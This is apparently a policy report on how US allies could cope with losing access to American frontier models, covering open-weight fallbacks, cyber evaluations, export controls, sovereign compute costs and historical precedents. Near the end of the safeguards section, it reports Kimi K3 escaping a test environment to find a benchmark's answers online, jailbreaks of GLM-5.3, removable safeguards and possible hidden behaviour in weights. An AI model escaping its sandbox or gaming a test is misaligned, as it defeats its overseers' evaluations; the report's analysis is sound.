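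Raschka's figures cover only publicly available closed models, so they probably understate the developers' real lead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI, for example, was briefing American officials on GPT-5.6 about six weeks before releasing it publicly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so a comparison of public models excludes it. An excluded state is therefore further behind the US government and its trusted partners than behind ordinary American customers.

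### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

In July the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined what a fallback model could do. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers two main tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to crash the program, then read and write memory it should not be able to access, then control the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally run code of its own choosing. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker hijack the target.

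The other test was The Last Ones, the small company network that Mythos Preview first completed in April. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 percent | 76 percent |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 flaws | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
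| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best models |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before, which scored 24 percent and got to step 11 on average. But Kimi K3's score came entirely from the earlier stages. An attacker can do little with a half-finished exploit. It is more useful to a defender, because a reliable crash is often enough to show that a flaw needs fixing.

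Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institutes also ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A foreign security team without trusted-partner status may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model whose safeguards block the team's requests.

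The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, might explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. That is plausible, since a closed model that refuses to write exploits produces few examples to train on. If open-weight models do depend on distillation, tighter American control of hosted access would eventually weaken these fallback models too.

Three months later Moonshot had a model, K3.1 Pro, that was much better at hacking. It uses the same base as K3 with far more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the score on the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3 to 81 percent.

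AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days (just under five months) after that launch, and AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held". By this measure, a foreign bank that had waited since June for Mythos 5 could have downloaded a comparable model in November.

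Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already closed the gap. Kimi K3's results a month later showed that this was premature. He was nearly right about Mythos 5, which stayed out of reach for only five months. But by December the best closed models could complete AISI's hardest range, which neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed.

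### What six months means for a cyber agency

Suppose a country lost access to all its American models on 1 December 2026, and its national cyber agency had to rely on an open-weight model six months behind the best closed models at hacking. That model would be roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models were in early June.

AISI's February trend gives a rough idea of the difference. The length of cyber task that a model can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so it would grow about 2.4 times in six months. If the agency's model could manage tasks that take an expert five hours, the best closed model could manage tasks that take twelve.

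For any particular network, the loss may be more sudden than that suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every attempt at AISI's hardest test network, and its two successors got through in every completed run. The agency's model dates from before that jump. If the agency tried it for a week on the health ministry's network, which is about as well defended as AISI's, and it found no way in, the agency might reasonably conclude that the network is secure. But an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could probably get in within a day if nobody was monitoring the network.

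The older model would still be useful because it could find many of the unpatched systems and weak passwords behind most real intrusions. But it would miss the difficult attack routes, which matter most when defending against a hostile state with better tools.

If the six-month lag held, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear around May 2027. The agency could download it that day, but so could every criminal group with the hardware to run it, which would leave the agency with no head start.

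Open models can already turn a published security fix into a working attack before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with Mozilla's fixes for Firefox, producing one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A national agency can run the same exercise to find out how quickly it needs to patch.

For ordinary office work, the lag hardly matters. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday tasks was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". (Mozilla wants people to use open models, but a ministry that mostly translates and summarises documents could probably manage with one.)

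### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes how the draft treats different kinds of access:

- It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, for example when a Chinese company installs one in a foreign data centre.
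- It does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface.
- It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.
- It offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off hosted access. But an American ally falling back on a Chinese model needs the weights, because hosted access would send sensitive requests to a Chinese company's servers, and Beijing could order that company to stop serving foreigners.

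Weights that are already public look likely to stay available. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights nineteen days after it appeared. Future releases are less certain, because officials could refuse or delay even a simplified licence. It is unclear whether publishing weights for the first time would always need a licence. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

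Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing could change its mind if a Chinese model were used in an attack on Chinese interests. Chinese developers can also hold back models or capabilities without a government order. According to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. Moonshot removed some of K3.1 Pro's hacking capabilities. An excluded state could find that its fallback arrives later or is weaker than expected, and it would have no government to appeal to because the developer made the decision.

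### What it takes to run one

A downloaded model is useless without computers that can run it. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 8-bit form. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, so just loading the model would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which is the same size. A frontier training cluster has about 100,000, so a national government could buy the hardware to run such a model long before it could train one. A hospital or small bank probably would not buy 64 chips. One installation can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a whole civil service would need more than one.

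Smaller models are easier to run but further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

### American pressure on Chinese open-weight models

Many foreign organisations would rent a model of this size from a cloud company, quite possibly an American one. The US government would then have some control over their access to the Chinese fallback as well.

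In July 2026 reports emerged that the US government was considering restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two campaigns against the idea. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science adviser and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It argued that the government should impose extra security requirements on services operated by Chinese companies, but not on published weights that American companies run on their own machines. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

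OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Krikorian told Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026) that American laboratories would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Supporters of open-weight models had commercial motives too, since start-ups want cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Nearly everyone making security arguments stood to gain commercially, though the arguments on either side may still be sound.

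According to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" by September. If the government reversed that decision, it could tell American cloud companies to stop running Kimi and American websites to stop distributing the weights. A Danish hospital that rented the model from an American cloud would lose it much as it lost Fable 5. A Danish ministry with the weights on its own machines would keep the model, though it might have trouble getting the next one.

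The US government can also make it harder for Moonshot to build that next model. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reported. Stricter enforcement of the chip controls would be aimed at China, but it could also delay the models that excluded allies hope to use.

### Removable safeguards and unreadable weights

The open-weight models that an excluded state would want have weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, which develops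 GLM, but the UK-US findings on Kimi K3 are similar. Stronger safeguards would not solve the problem, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with further training.

This may be convenient for a national cyber agency, which can test its own systems without meeting refusals or asking Washington for special access, but it is just as convenient for attackers.

Moonshot removed material about cyber attacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it unusual for a company to describe such a cut so frankly in a launch post. The effect was modest. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cut. The cut also makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders, and a skilled group could probably restore some of the lost ability with further training.

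Kimi's origin is a separate worry. A state that downloads the model can't rule out hidden behaviour, such as a tendency to write slightly insecure code for certain users, because the model consists of 2.8 trillion numbers that nobody can read. The UK-US assessment measured Kimi K3's hacking ability but did not check for hidden behaviour. One of the standard methods for loading K3.1 Pro also runs code that Moonshot supplies with the weights, though an agency can read that code first.

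Keeping the model on an isolated machine would stop it from sending data to China, but would not protect a live system if officials copied the model's faulty code into it. Isolation can also fail. In August Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, although American models had also escaped from test environments that summer.

A government that can't accept a Chinese model could use Amazon's Ergo instead, but it would be about six months behind the best public models rather than three.

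## What can allied states do to protect themselves?

An allied state can make another cutoff much less damaging by storing an open-weight model, buying computers to run it and practising the switch, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Training its own frontier model would cost billions and still require American chips. Spending at home cannot secure the newest American models, because the US government controls access to them. An ally has to negotiate for that access, and most allies have less to bargain with than it first appears.

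### Training a national frontier model

Suppose Canada spent $1 billion in 2027 on a training run that matched the leaders. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020, matching them again would cost $3.5 billion in 2028 and about $12 billion in 2029.

The trend may not hold, because developers are running short of power, capital and data. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. They put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. Some of their figures are rough because they come from a consultancy.

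Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a year-old model is cheaper and takes roughly a third of the original computing. But Canada can already download, for free, a model about three months behind the best public ones. Training its own would mainly give it a model whose origins it knows and whose languages it chose.

About 40 percent of government-backed model projects train from scratch, and all of the resulting models lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger ones, with 519 billion. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, compared with about 100,000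 chips in a frontier cluster.

Most governments are spending far less than required. The Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS updated in August, tracks 184 projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and countries outside the ten biggest spenders rarely total more than a few hundred million dollars each.

American companies take part in about half of the infrastructure and model projects, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, though some may have undisclosed partners. CNAS concludes that a state that builds data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer of American technology.

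Allied states can manage a dependence on American chips much more easily than a dependence on hosted models, because a ban on chip sales takes far longer to do harm than the loss of hosted access.

### Keeping a working model at home

Inference sovereignty is far cheaper. Suppose the Danish tax authority uses Claude to sort letters and check its code. To prepare for a cutoff, it would download the weights of a good open-weight model and keep copies on its own disks, since the US government might order American websites to stop distributing them. It would also need enough chips for all the staff who might switch at once. It would route every request through software that can send it to either model, so that nobody would have to rewrite anything when the cutoff came.

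The first switch to another model would probably still go badly. Instructions written for Claude may not work well with the new model, and its answers may come in a format that the authority's other software can't read. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend testing the switch regularly.

They also recommend using at least two outside suppliers, preferably in different producer states. Few allied governments would send tax records to a Chinese company, so both suppliers would often be American. Two American suppliers would have been enough in June, when the ban covered only Anthropic, but they would not help if Washington barred every American developer from serving foreign customers.

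The United States takes similar precautions itself. Its national security memorandum of 5 June directs agencies to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that inference sovereignty for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A state can save money by renting space in an existing data centre instead of building one. Canada expects a new data centre in Ontario to cost CA$1.5 billion to CA$1.85 billion, according to DCD's *Canada puts out Advanced Procurement Notice for data center in Ontario*.

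With all this in place, Denmark's tax office could keep working during a cutoff, but its cyber agency would still be using models months behind the best at hacking. Denmark could narrow that gap by licensing a closed model to run on its own machines. But the developer would have to trust Denmark with the weights, and Washington could still block the next version.

### What Estonia could buy for $40 million

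Chip prices depend heavily on the size of the order. In a 100,000-chip cluster, each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000. At that rate, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommended as a minimum for Kimi K3 would cost two to three million dollars, but a small buyer would probably pay more. France spent €25 million on a 112-chip addition to its Adastra supercomputer, according to the index. That is about $236,000 per chip, so 64 chips would cost about $15 million.

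Suppose Estonia had $40 million to spend over three years and paid a price in between:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two 64-chip installations in separate buildings | $150,000 per chip | $19.2 million |
| Power, space and maintenance | $2 million a year | $6 million |
| Twelve engineers and testers | $250,000 each a year, with overheads | $9 million |
| An Estonian-language version of an open-weight model | Woodward and Rogoyski's range is single-digit millions | $3 million |
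| Adapting agencies' software and practising the switch | Whatever is left | $2.8 million |

The staff and running costs are guesses, but the total shows what is within reach. The cyber agency, the emergency services and the grid operator could all keep a capable model through a cutoff, even if one building lost power. Estonia could not offer the same to every civil servant. For comparison, the University of Cape Town has a $4.2 million grant for shared AI computing and aims to serve about 100 users in its first year. (Those are researchers, who may need far more computing per person than an official with a letter to translate.)

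Twelve people also can't do what AISI does. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a proper programme for testing models and training staff to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Estonia's team could check how well a model works on Estonian systems and rely on published British findings for the rest.

### Pooling money: the EU's gigafactories

Estonia can also buy computing power with other EU members. It is one of 18 that have signed a joint purchasing agreement for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The EU wants up to seven of them.

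Companies would build and run the sites, while the EU and national governments would commit to buying computing time. A consortium can show investors that commitment when it raises the rest of the money. In return, the public funders get a share of the site's computing capacity for five years, as EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* explains. (EuroHPC JU is the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries.)

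The EU plans to build seven AI gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, about as many as the roughly 550,000 that SpaceXAI already has at a single American site, Colossus 2.

Most of the money is also uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports a headline figure of €30 billion, with €10 billion from public funds and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future counts only about €1 billion of firm EU money, which member states should match. Most of the remaining public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs the members' agreement.

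Private investors would have to fund roughly nine-tenths of even the smallest site Portugal could build at Sines. Portugal can put up to €200 million into its bid, and EuroHPC JU would match that, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). At the programme's average of about €50,000 per chip, the smallest permitted site would cost €3.75 billion.

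The timetable has slipped too. Bids were due on 12 November, but in October the EU moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids by October proves little on its own. On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for one of the two lots again, to 4 February 2027, to let governments finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Under the original plan, EuroHPC JU would have chosen the winners in early 2027 and the sites would have opened within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

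A gigafactory in Europe would give Estonia a share of a far larger computer than it could afford alone. The chips would still be American, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Pooling works best when members need the computers at different times, but a cutoff would probably hit all 18 countries on the same night, as the June ban did. Estonia would then have only its own share, so the members should agree beforehand on whose work comes first.

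Allies could instead pool resources with the United States. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an American-led partnership of governments and companies that would train frontier models jointly. Allies would have a stronger position as partners than as customers. But private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, so the United States has little need for money from Estonia or even Canada.

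### Negotiating guarantees

Only an agreement with the US government can protect an ally's access to the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek the kind of standing assurances that states already negotiate for energy and defence supplies. The main terms would have made a difference in June:

- With a few days' notice, allied agencies could have switched to a fallback in good order. American officials would surely insist on an exception for emergencies, and they regarded June as one.
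- Published criteria would have told allies which abilities or faults in a model might lead to a ban.
- An exemption for defenders would have kept Mythos 5 running at named cyber agencies, banks and power companies. Lutnick's list of 26 June did this for American institutions, so the method exists.
- A remedy, such as the right to buy a replacement service, would have given customers something in return for what they lost.

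The exemption seems the most valuable of these and the easiest to grant.

Such a deal costs little money, but Washington may ask for concessions. It has already obtained promises from the United Arab Emirates on investment and technology security. The EU has ruled out trading away its AI laws.

Allies could write terms of access into deals made under the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of US companies compete for federal support to sell packages of chips, cloud services and models abroad. The Commerce Department opened applications in April, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski want such packages to include enforceable guarantees of continued service. But an is-informed letter from BIS would override a seller's promise, so the Commerce Department itself would have to sign the guarantee.

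Even then, a later administration could abandon the agreement, as the Trump administration dropped the 2025 ranking of allies. CNAS (2026) observed in February that many countries were already hedging against a change of rules in Washington. Europe had similar doubts about American satellite navigation and built its own system, Galileo. Congress could make a guarantee harder to break by writing it into law, for example by adding to the Remote Access Security Act a duty to notify listed allies.

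### What allies have to bargain with

A threat works only if the other side believes the ally would carry it out despite the harm to itself, which is hard to believe of the most powerful threats.

The Dutch government could in theory stop ASML from exporting its chipmaking machines. ASML would lose sales at once, but chipmakers would keep using the machines they have, so it could take months or years for a chip shortage to reach an American AI developer. The shortage would also hurt everyone else who buys advanced chips, including the EU's gigafactories. If the banned users were Canadian, Canada would have to persuade the Dutch to accept this harm on its behalf.

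Land and electricity are easier to withhold. In November the Australian state of Queensland told a local council to delay its decision on a 1.44-gigawatt data centre for Anthropic, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). The delay lasts 60 business days, while the state finishes its data-centre rules and considers making the decision itself. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price per gigawatt, the project would cost more than $50 billion.

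Queensland does not appear to have linked the pause to model access. If Australia made that link, the threat would be believable, because Australia would lose little at first by delaying. But a delay would punish Anthropic, which opposed the June ban, for a decision by the Commerce Department, and Anthropic could build elsewhere. Australia might get more from a condition in the permit, such as the right to run its own fallback on some of the site's computers during a cutoff.

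Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign customers provide a growing share of American developers' revenue. This gives developers a reason to lobby against bans, but the government overrode that interest in June. A threat to boycott American models would not be very convincing, since foreign companies buy them because they are good. It is more believable that customers will gradually move some of their work to other suppliers, because that protects them whatever Washington does.

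A tested fallback also improves an ally's position in talks. If Denmark can run its tax office without Claude, it can refuse a bad offer and wait for a better one.

### How well has the United Kingdom prepared?

Britain has tried nearly every option except building a frontier model. It is strongest in testing, where AISI has skills that American developers want. AISI kept its early access despite a White House attempt to stop it, and no other ally can claim the same. In a policy paper, the UK Government also promised the institute guaranteed time on public computers.

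Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year of January 2025, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The government has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion by 2030. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 26 to 36 times as much.

In June the UK government launched a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, including a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030. About £400 million of that is for chips, including £150 million for chips that run finished models, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents the plan as protection against bans like the one in June, arguing that "if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else holds the off switch". The argument is fair, but ministers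 announced the plan days before the ban, so they can't have designed it as a response.

The Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to support British AI companies. It can give each company up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. SK Telecom's 73-day run used between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours and produced a model well behind the frontier. The largest British award would cover roughly half of that run, though the comparison is loose because the chips may differ. In November the state also invested in Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, which might one day reduce the need for Nvidia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

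Britain's national model is Lumen Sovereign. The London company Cosine is training it on the Isambard-AI supercomputer with support from BT, HSBC and the defence company BAE (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). It can run on networks with no internet connection (Mobile News, *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*), which would suit secret work. It was due for release in late 2026, with weights that anyone can download.

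The part of Britain's response that would matter most immediately after a cutoff came last and cost the least. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that on 2 December the government awarded the first two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme. Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap one model for another without replacing the underlying systems.

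If Washington cut Britain off from American models tomorrow, officials could probably load an open-weight model onto Isambard-AI, but they would have to displace the researchers who use it. Most departments' software would not be ready to switch. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. That seems right for access to the newest models, but the exposure is also practical until departments have practised working without American ones.

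### Is the money wasted?

A finance minister could make a good case against this spending. The June ban lasted eighteen days, and most customers lost a model they had been using for only three days. Other American models stayed on sale throughout. A supercomputer bought to guard against another ban loses value every year, even if no ban comes. National models are usually worse than models that can be downloaded for free, and nearly all the hardware is still American. Most intrusions still exploit basic security failings, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that money spent on fixing those "almost certainly buys more protection today" than money spent on training models.

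The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also cautions against states trying to build everything themselves. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, it argues that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI they can already get. A government that spends its money and best engineers on an inferior national model may leave its hospitals and schools with less useful AI.

However, a fallback only has to keep essential work going, so it doesn't have to match the frontier. An older model can do much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through alerts, deciding what to patch first and reviewing code. Sometimes a weaker model is even the better choice. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a national model well below the frontier, and CNAS reports that the adapted version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

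June was also a mild test compared with a six-month ban on every American model, which would do far more harm. A state could not assemble a fallback in the first week of such a ban, when every other ally would be trying to buy the same chips.

The sceptic is right about national frontier models and probably about many of the smaller models that governments train from scratch. A fallback on the scale of Estonia's is easier to justify, as long as the state also patches its systems. Saving the weights is worthwhile before a government can afford the chips to run them, because even Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

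## Does withholding technology from allies serve the state that does it?

Withholding a frontier model from allies can serve the United States for a few weeks, while defenders use the model to find flaws and software makers fix them. After that, Washington loses help, customers and goodwill in return for little extra safety. Four earlier cases in which the United States kept technology from its allies give some idea of how allies respond, although none involved anything quite like a hosted model.

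### Atomic secrets, 1947 to 1958

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the two countries would keep working together after the war unless both decided to stop. Roosevelt died seven months later, hardly anyone else in his government knew of the agreement, and the American copy went missing. When the British sent a photocopy, Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, questioned whether it was genuine, according to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal.

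In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. From January 1947 American officials could not share nuclear weapons information with any country, including Britain and Canada. Congress had some reason to fear leaks through allies. While it was debating the bill, news broke that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. (Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, had done the same, but nobody knew that yet.)

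Britain decided that January to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. A month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which made the British design look out of date. Britain started again and had a working hydrogen bomb by November 1957. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, and the two governments then signed the agreement under which they still exchange weapons research, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes. At a meeting in August 1958, the Americans disclosed nine warhead designs and the British seven, some of which impressed the Americans.

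Even then, American law did not allow the transfer of complete weapons. One MP asked the prime minister whether Britain would therefore have to pay for "extra duplication of production", according to Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy* (1958).

The cutoff lasted eleven and a half years. It did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, and it made Britain repeat work the Americans had already done. But the alliance survived, and Britain hosted American bombers from 1948. The British nuclear engineer Leonard Owen thought the Act "was probably one of the best things that happened", because it made the British think for themselves.

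Britain could start work on a bomb again because its scientists had worked on the original, whereas a Canadian bank that has used Mythos for a year has learned nothing about how to build the model.

### The F-22 fighter

In 1998 Congress barred the government from approving any foreign sale of the F-22, a stealth fighter. Japan still wanted to buy it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) sets out the arguments at the time. Japan had no record of reselling American technology, but members of its armed forces had leaked secret data about the Aegis naval weapon system in 2002. Japan would probably have wanted to build some of the aircraft itself, and some Americans worried that its companies would use what they learned to compete with American ones.

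Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, also pointed to a practical problem. The F-22 was not designed for export, and making a version safe to sell "even to as trusted a partner as Japan" would be expensive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*.

The ban also hurt the United States. The Air Force wanted 381 F-22s but had money for 183, and a Japanese order could have kept the production line open. Instead, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2013) reports, Congress agreed to end production at 187, and the line closed with its tools in storage. Japan bought the F-35, another American stealth fighter, according to the National Security Journal.

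The refusal to sell Japan the F-22 is the best precedent for restriction, because the United States protected the aircraft's secrets and kept both the customer and the alliance. But it had a good substitute to sell, and it had promised to defend Japan, so American F-22s could help protect Japanese airspace. Washington has made no comparable promise to look for vulnerabilities in Japanese banks' software. A frontier model's lead over its rivals also lasts months, whereas a fighter's can last decades.

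### Blurred GPS and Galileo

GPS began as a military system, and through the 1990s the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), President Bill Clinton announced that the military would stop doing this at midnight on 1 May, which let civilians locate themselves up to ten times more accurately.

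By then Europe was planning its own system, Galileo. It had first explored a joint system with the United States, but the Americans would not consider joint ownership or a real European role in controlling GPS. EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation*, a summary of the European Commission's 1999 proposal, puts the expected cost of Galileo at €2.2 billion to €2.95 billion up to 2008. Europe also had commercial motives, but the European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason.

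American officials doubted that Europe was building Galileo because it feared losing access to GPS. They suspected a commercial motive or a wish for some control over US military operations. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) put the likelihood that Washington would shut off GPS for Europe at "nil". The officials also thought Europe should spend the money on its weak armed forces. In 2003 they accepted that they could not stop Galileo, and the two sides then agreed to make the systems compatible.

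Lewis also reports that the White House stopped blurring the GPS signal six years ahead of its own deadline, partly because it feared that other countries would build their own systems. Europe's plan to build one therefore helped bring a more accurate signal to everyone who kept using GPS. Europe also invited other countries to join its system, Galileo, including China, which wanted satellite navigation for its armed forces. An ally that builds its own technology can end up sharing it with a country that worries Washington.

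A threat to build a rival frontier model is less believable than a threat to build a rival satellite system, because a model needs replacing within months while satellites last for years. Galileo's entire original budget would pay for perhaps one to three of the training runs that forecasters expect in late 2027.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it at home, but exporting it required a licence. The federal government investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written an email encryption program called PGP, after copies spread abroad. His supporters got around the rules by publishing the program's source code as a book, because printed books were exempt. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

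Software companies responded to the rules by selling "export-grade" versions with deliberately weak encryption. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000, but many programs still supported the weak encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it, and the US National Security Agency's website was among those at risk.

In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody concludes that controls on AI models will fail in the same way, because a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. That is true of open-weight models and stolen weights, but not of hosted models. Nobody abroad had a copy of Fable 5 to pass on, so the June order cut off its foreign users. Programmers could also write strong encryption on an ordinary computer from published mathematics, but nobody can build a frontier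 model that way. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a control can do a lot of harm before it fails.

These four episodes are well known partly because they caused quarrels. The United States has shared its nuclear submarine reactors only with Britain and, more recently, Australia, and few people cite withholding them from other allies as a failure.

### The case for restriction

The best case for keeping a new model from allies for a while rests on four premises:

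1. The model can do serious harm in the wrong hands.
2. Wider access makes misuse or theft more likely.
3. Nobody can vet foreign users quickly.
4. A delay gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers get the model.

The first premise is hard to dispute for the newest models, since two of them have broken into AISI's hardest test network. It was weaker for Fable 5 in June, because GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, was still on sale.

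The second argument is sound for models without cyber safeguards. If each approved organisation had a one in a thousand chance each year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10 percent with 100 organisations and about 22 percent with 250. That rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Such a leak also matters more than it once did. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, points out in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that technology always leaked, but that leaks made less difference when the United States had no capable and hostile competitor close behind.

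Adding users raises the risk of stolen weights much less, because hosted access doesn't put copies of the weights in more places. The extra 150 organisations add the same risk whether they are in Ohio or Ontario. The French law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, objected that the June order sorted people by nationality rather than threat. It denied the models to a French engineer protecting a power grid but did not apply to an American criminal.

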